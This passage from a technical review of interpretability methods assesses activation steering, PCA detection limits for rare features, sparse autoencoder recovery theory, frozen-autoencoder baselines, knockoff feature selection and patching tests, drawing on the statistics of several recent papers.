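Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, measured which part of a vector produces its steering effect. They built CAA vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, where A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". When they reassigned the letters, the vectors mostly kept pushing towards the old letter instead of the old meaning. They then isolated the component of each vector to which the model's choice of letter was most sensitive. It had 15% of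 the squared length and produced 96% of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector produced about 1%. An estimate could therefore have an overlap of 0.85 with the full vector and almost none of this effect. Vectors from another dataset, of moral judgements, however, followed the meaning.

Good decoding doesn't guarantee good steering either. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story. The probes worked better in Gemma than in OLMo. In OLMo, steering along the probe direction for social events raised their share in the stories by 17 percentage points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 24. In Gemma, strong steering in either direction reduced the share, and the text often broke down. The Gemma test used only 30 stories per condition and one layer, so another set-up might have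 worked.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested whether the separation between positive and negative examples correlates with steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. The correlation was −0.045 (p = 0.756). With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a strong relationship but not a modest one. The paper also inconsistently describes separation as both a difference in activations and a difference in trait scores.

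A weak correlation is unsurprising if separation means the length of the mean difference. Noise inflates this length, as it did in Hai and Li's simulations, so noisy behaviours look well separated. This would also explain why Bas and Novak saw the measured difference shrink while steering improved as they added examples.

Measures that compare the signal with the noise better predict how well steering works. Across 36 behaviours, Braun found that steering worked better when individual pair differences pointed in a similar direction to their mean, and when positive and negative activations overlapped less along that direction. Agreement with the mean is closely related to the quantity A, which is large when most of each difference lies along the mean direction. For the behaviours that steer most reliably, sign-flipped vectors are therefore likely to resemble the original most closely, which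 leaves the sign-flip control with the least power.

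## Sparse dictionary features and rare signals

A sparse autoencoder is trained on activations alone, without labels or contrast pairs, so PCA is the natural method to compare it with. But an autoencoder is meant to find features that may be active on one token in a thousand or one in a million, and such features add very little variance to the activations.

### The threshold as a frequency

Suppose that a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, where it adds a vector of length a to the activation. It then adds a variance of p(1 − p)a² along its direction, so its spike strength is

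ℓ = p(1 − p)a²/σ²

and PCA can detect it only with more than d/ℓ² tokens. For d = 4,096 and a = 10σ, this gives:

| Share of tokens with the feature | ℓ | Tokens needed | Active tokens among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 4,200 | 42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 410,000 | 410 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.010 | 41 million | 4,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0010 | 4.1 billion | 41,000 |

Any method needs more text to find a rarer feature, but PCA also needs more occurrences of it, as the last column shows, because every token where the feature is inactive adds noise to the covariance matrix and no signal. PCA needs a hundred times as many tokens to detect a feature that is ten times rarer, and sixteen times as many if the feature's size a is halved. With 500 million tokens, a common amount for training sparse autoencoders, PCA could detect features of size 10σ down to a frequency of about one token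 in 35,000.

Someone who knew which tokens had the feature could average their activations. By the formulas for labelled data, three active tokens would be enough to detect the feature at three standard deviations, and 41 would give an overlap of 0.5. Collecting 41 occurrences of the rarest feature in the table takes about 4 million tokens, while PCA needs 8 billion tokens to reach the same overlap.

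### What the covariance leaves out

The covariance records how much the activations vary along a direction, but not whether the variance comes from small changes at every token or large changes at a few. For a sparse feature, that difference is very informative. Along the true direction, almost every token lies within a few σ of zero and a handful lie near 10σ, which Gaussian noise would practically never produce. The hard part is finding the direction. (Sparsity here means that few tokens have the feature. The phase diagrams of Jin and colleagues were about features confined to few coordinates.)

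Comparing tokens with each other can reveal a rare feature. The inner product of two noise vectors has a standard deviation of σ²√d, or 64σ², and a shared feature adds a² to the inner product. With a = 25σ, this adds 625σ², almost ten standard deviations. There are 20 billion pairs among 200,000 tokens, but chance alone rarely produces an inner product above seven standard deviations, so a feature that occurs only twice would stand out. At that rate of one occurrence per 100,000 tokens, PCA would need 105 million tokens to detect the feature. With a = 10σ, however, the shared feature adds only 1.6 standard deviations, too little to distinguish the pair from the others. The comparison would be harder on real activations, because tokens resemble each other for many other reasons.

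Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, derive the limits of such methods. In their model, each observation belongs to one of K groups and equals its group's centre plus Gaussian noise. This is a dictionary of K features with exactly one active on each token, so each has frequency 1/K. In their analysis, PCA-based clustering in high dimension requires (a/σ)² to exceed about √(dK²/n), which is ℓ > √γ with p = 1/K. Comparing distances between observations works if (a/σ)² exceeds about √d, whatever the frequency. With unlimited computing time, (a/σ)² would only need to be large compared with both √(dK ln K/n) and ln K.

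The gap between these limits comes from having many groups. *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering* (2024) points out that with two groups, as in the film-review example, efficient methods do as well as any method could.

### More features than dimensions

The detection threshold also assumes a few spikes above a separate noise bulk. The earlier example of 40,960 random features in 4,096 dimensions violates this assumption because the eigenvalues look exactly like noise. Carpentier and Verzelen mention an even worse case for PCA, in which the centres are d perpendicular vectors of equal length and their opposites. The covariance is then the same in every direction, so PCA would find nothing even with unlimited data.

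An efficient method then has to use higher-order statistics, such as averages of products of three coordinates instead of two. For random centres and K greater than d, Carpentier and Verzelen find that the limit is roughly

(a/σ)² > √d × min(1, (K²/n)^(1/q))

where q is the smallest whole number for which d^(q/2) is at least K. The formula leaves out slowly growing factors, so it gives only orders of magnitude. It is also a limit for low-degree polynomials of the data, a class that performs as well as the best known efficient algorithms on many problems. Failure of this class is good evidence that a problem is hard but no proof, and one standard conjecture that would have made the link exact has recently turned out to be false.

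A dictionary of 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions has a q of 3. For this dictionary, higher-order statistics start to help only when n exceeds K², which is 4.3 billion tokens. Below that, features need a size of about 8σ. With a trillion tokens, the requirement falls to about 3σ. An exhaustive search could in principle reach roughly the same threshold with 500 million tokens, but no computer could carry it out. *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning* (2015) also shows, by another route, that for very sparse features at a fixed noise level, the number of samples has to grow with the square of the dictionary size.

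These formulas are a better guide than ℓ = √γ to what an autoencoder might find, but they assume one active feature per token and Gaussian noise. *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2024) treats a case with many features active at once. The observed matrix is XXᵀ plus symmetric noise, and the number of columns of X grows in proportion to the dimension. There is no BBP transition, because any signal changes the shape of the whole bulk. Rotating the columns of X into one another leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so only their non-Gaussian distribution can identify them. Simulations suggest a different transition, above which the individual columns of X can be recovered in principle, though doing so is computationally hard. Below it, the eigenvalues contain all the useful information, which is enough to remove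 some of the noise but not to recover the columns.

### Recovery theorems for autoencoders

An actual sparse autoencoder is trained by gradient descent, which may fall well short of these limits. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that one training rule recovers every feature under certain conditions. The rule adjusts each neuron's bias so that the neuron is active on a chosen fraction of the data. The main conditions are:

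- No feature is much rarer than the most common one.
- Each feature is strong on a reasonable share of the inputs that contain it.
- The autoencoder is wide enough, with a required width that grows exponentially as features get weaker.
- The neurons' activation frequency is above the features' frequency f but below roughly √f.

By the last condition, a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens needs a neuron active on at most about one token in 300. An improved version of the rule therefore sets a different target frequency for each group of neurons.

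In simulations with 384 features in 100 dimensions, the basic rule recovered far fewer of the rarer features once their frequency fell below 0.3 times that of the common ones. The grouped version still recovered a good portion of them when that ratio was below 0.1. The theorem's width requirement is very conservative, since it would call for hundreds of millions of neurons for these data and the simulations used 1,024.

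This theorem's result depends on a feature's frequency relative to other features, whereas the PCA threshold depends on its absolute frequency. The theorem also assumes that activations are sums of features with no noise, so it can't serve as a null baseline. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery for ordinary autoencoders only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input contains a single feature.

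More data helps only if the training objective has a unique best dictionary and training finds it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, state these conditions formally and measure how similar dictionaries become as data grows. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 5 to 50 million tokens and matched their features one to one with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of features strictly matched, rising to 29% with 50 million. A plateau in reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has stopped changing.

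### How much of a known dictionary do autoencoders find?

Researchers can test recovery directly by building activations from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

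When all features were equally common, three of the types recovered almost nothing. With BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a dictionary direction, although it explained 67% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. It keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this constraint allowed fewer other solutions.

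The TopK result shows that the covariance threshold does not limit autoencoders. With 3,200 equally common random features in 100 dimensions, the eigenvalues of the true covariance lie between about 0.68 and 1.38 times their average. They form a single bulk without outliers, so PCA could not have found any of the features, even with unlimited data.

In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four autoencoder types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Training favors frequent features because leaving out a feature adds about pa² to the squared error, so learning a rare one reduces the loss very little. The same quantity determines spike strength.

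*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes a similar failure on data with 256 true features. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they used 10 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained, and no run recovered the full dictionary. Explained variance is even less informative on real activations with a dominant component. Delisle and Tan describe autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant component.

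### Frozen autoencoders

On real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by preventing part of the autoencoder from learning. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each dictionary feature is, and a decoder, which holds the directions that the features add to the reconstruction. The three baselines are:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change.
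- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine which inputs activate a feature, and training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.

This control uses a trained language model and a partly random autoencoder, whereas the control by Heap and colleagues used ordinary autoencoders trained on random networks.

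The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 500 million tokens and dictionaries of 73,728 features. For BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active features, the averages over three runs were:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
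| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns show accuracy on SAEBench's sparse-probing tasks using one or five dictionary features. Causal editing tests whether changing some features alters one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. Korznikov and colleagues scored automated interpretability on 200 features of each autoencoder. They report scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for full training in the abstract.

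No single baseline matched the fully trained autoencoders on every measure. The abstract says that the baselines "match" them, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across all the models and autoencoder types with repeated runs, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three runs per group, the remaining comparisons may have lacked the statistical power to detect a difference.

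The soft-frozen decoder is also a weaker null than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within its reach is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match, but a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above chance. In the steering experiments of the previous section, a cosine of 0.3 was enough for almost three quarters of the effect. The baseline's success may therefore mean that rough directions are good enough for the benchmarks, rather than that the autoencoder learned no features. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a true feature, lowered the causal-editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

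The fully frozen decoder tests the directions more cleanly, but its encoder still learns when each feature should be active, and probing uses only those feature activations. Its random directions also came from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they already contained what PCA could have learned.

The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its probes performed at chance. The fully trained version scored 0.527, so the benchmark barely distinguishes a good dictionary from a useless one on this model.

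Large dictionaries make high probing scores easier to reach by chance, because the researcher picks the best of tens of thousands of features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measured this effect on image models. The score for matching dictionary features to human-labelled concepts rose steadily with dictionary size even for untrained autoencoders, so the study subtracted the untrained score. After this correction, one type of autoencoder scored close to zero with its smallest dictionaries.

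There doesn't seem to be a published rebuttal of *Sanity Checks*. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Other researchers now run similar controls. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes 18 frozen-decoder runs alongside 90 ordinary ones. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), trained autoencoders had clearly lower reconstruction error than those with random decoders. In one setting, the trained autoencoders left 10.5% of the variance unexplained with 552 active features, while those with random decoders left 18.5% unexplained with 1,177.

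The same study also trains autoencoders on artificial Gaussian tokens. A similar baseline could help detect structure that the detection threshold misses. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the real activations would give the same PCA results but contain no sparse features. If an autoencoder reconstructed the real activations much better than this data, the difference would have to come from structure beyond the covariance.

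### Knockoffs

The baselines so far apply to a dictionary as a whole. To find which of its features are related to sentiment, for example, a researcher has to run thousands of tests, and a Bonferroni correction would make each one very strict. A more lenient standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. A rate of 10% allows about one false positive in every ten selected features.

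Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls this rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The method works as follows:

1. For each dictionary feature, generate a copy that has the same correlations with all the other features as the original does. Don't look at the labels while doing so.
2. Train one classifier to predict the labels from the originals and the copies together.
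3. For each feature, compute W, the size of the original's weight minus the size of the copy's weight.
4. Choose the smallest cut-off t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select every feature with W ≥ t.

If a feature gives the classifier no information beyond what the other features provide, the feature and its copy are interchangeable, and W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W above t. Because of the added 1, the method selects either at least ten features or none.

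Enkhbayar applied this to an autoencoder for Pythia-70M with 32,768 features, using 4,096 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With a cut-off of 0.158, the method selected 129 of the 512 features with the highest average activation. At most 11 features can have had a W below −0.158. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

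The 10% guarantee depends on the copies being interchangeable with the originals. Enkhbayar generates them from a Gaussian model, which reproduces only means and covariances. Autoencoder features are never negative and are often exactly zero, while Gaussian copies can be negative and are almost never exactly zero. One of the selected features was inactive on about 95% of inputs.

This mismatch can produce false discoveries. Suppose sentiment depends on whether feature A is active, but not on how strongly. A second feature, B, is active on the same inputs as A and adds nothing once A is known. Because the classifier is linear, the strength of A's activation predicts sentiment imperfectly, and B improves the prediction by indicating that A is active. B's Gaussian copy has the right correlation with A but doesn't switch on and off with it, so it helps less. B then tends to get a positive W even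 though it is a null feature. The abstract mentions the Gaussian model, but according to the list of contributions, the guarantee needs no assumption of normality. A researcher could check the actual error rate by generating artificial labels from a known subset of the real features and counting the false selections.

Choosing features by average activation doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't invalidate the test. But average activation is roughly how often a feature is active times how strongly it activates, so this choice removes rare features before the test begins. The result applies only to the 1.6% of the dictionary that was tested.

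The largest problem is the word "real", because the method tests whether a feature helps to predict sentiment given the other 511. A feature that responds perfectly to dates would fail this test, even though it isn't noise. A selected feature might detect a word that happens to be common in positive reviews, and Pythia might not use the feature for anything. Enkhbayar also describes features with strongly negative W as misleading, but about half of all null features should have negative values under the method's assumptions.

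The supporting evidence is also weak. The selected features' values of W are on average 5.4 times as large as those of the rejected features, but selecting the largest values guarantees such a gap. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training data. According to the main text, its inputs were all 512 features and their copies. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 sentences, an ordinary least-squares fit to random labels would reach about 72% training accuracy.

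### Patching against random features

Researchers can test whether a network uses a dictionary feature by patching it (replacing its value with its value on another input) and measuring how the output changes. As with steering vectors, the size of the change means little without a comparison.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* makes this comparison in a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings suggested by option prices. The researchers could list the concepts in advance because the inputs have known meanings. Five families of concepts appeared consistently in autoencoders trained from different random starts. These were moneyness (how far an option's agreed price lies from the current market price), the market price itself, interest rates, and two measures of how volatility had recently varied between options.

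The researchers compared patching each feature with patching randomly chosen features from the same dictionary. Moneyness had 4.49 times the effect of the random features (p < 0.001), while the other four families had effects no larger than the baseline. Yet probes on the autoencoder's features could predict several of these concepts on new data, with an R² between 0.27 and 0.49 for the four that the study reports. Consistency across runs and successful probing were therefore poor predictors of a single feature's effect.

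The study goes further than its evidence in concluding that the concepts an autoencoder encodes and the concepts the network uses are distinct populations. The random features used as a baseline come from the same dictionary, so the network probably uses many of them, and a feature that only matches this baseline may matter as much as a typical one. Information about interest rates could also be spread over several features, in which case patching one would change little even if the network relied on the concept.

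Patching two features together avoids part of this problem. Patching moneyness and recent skew (the difference in volatility between options with low and high agreed prices) had a larger effect than patching most of 300 random pairs (p = 0.030). But five families form ten pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for ten tests would require p ≤ 0.005.
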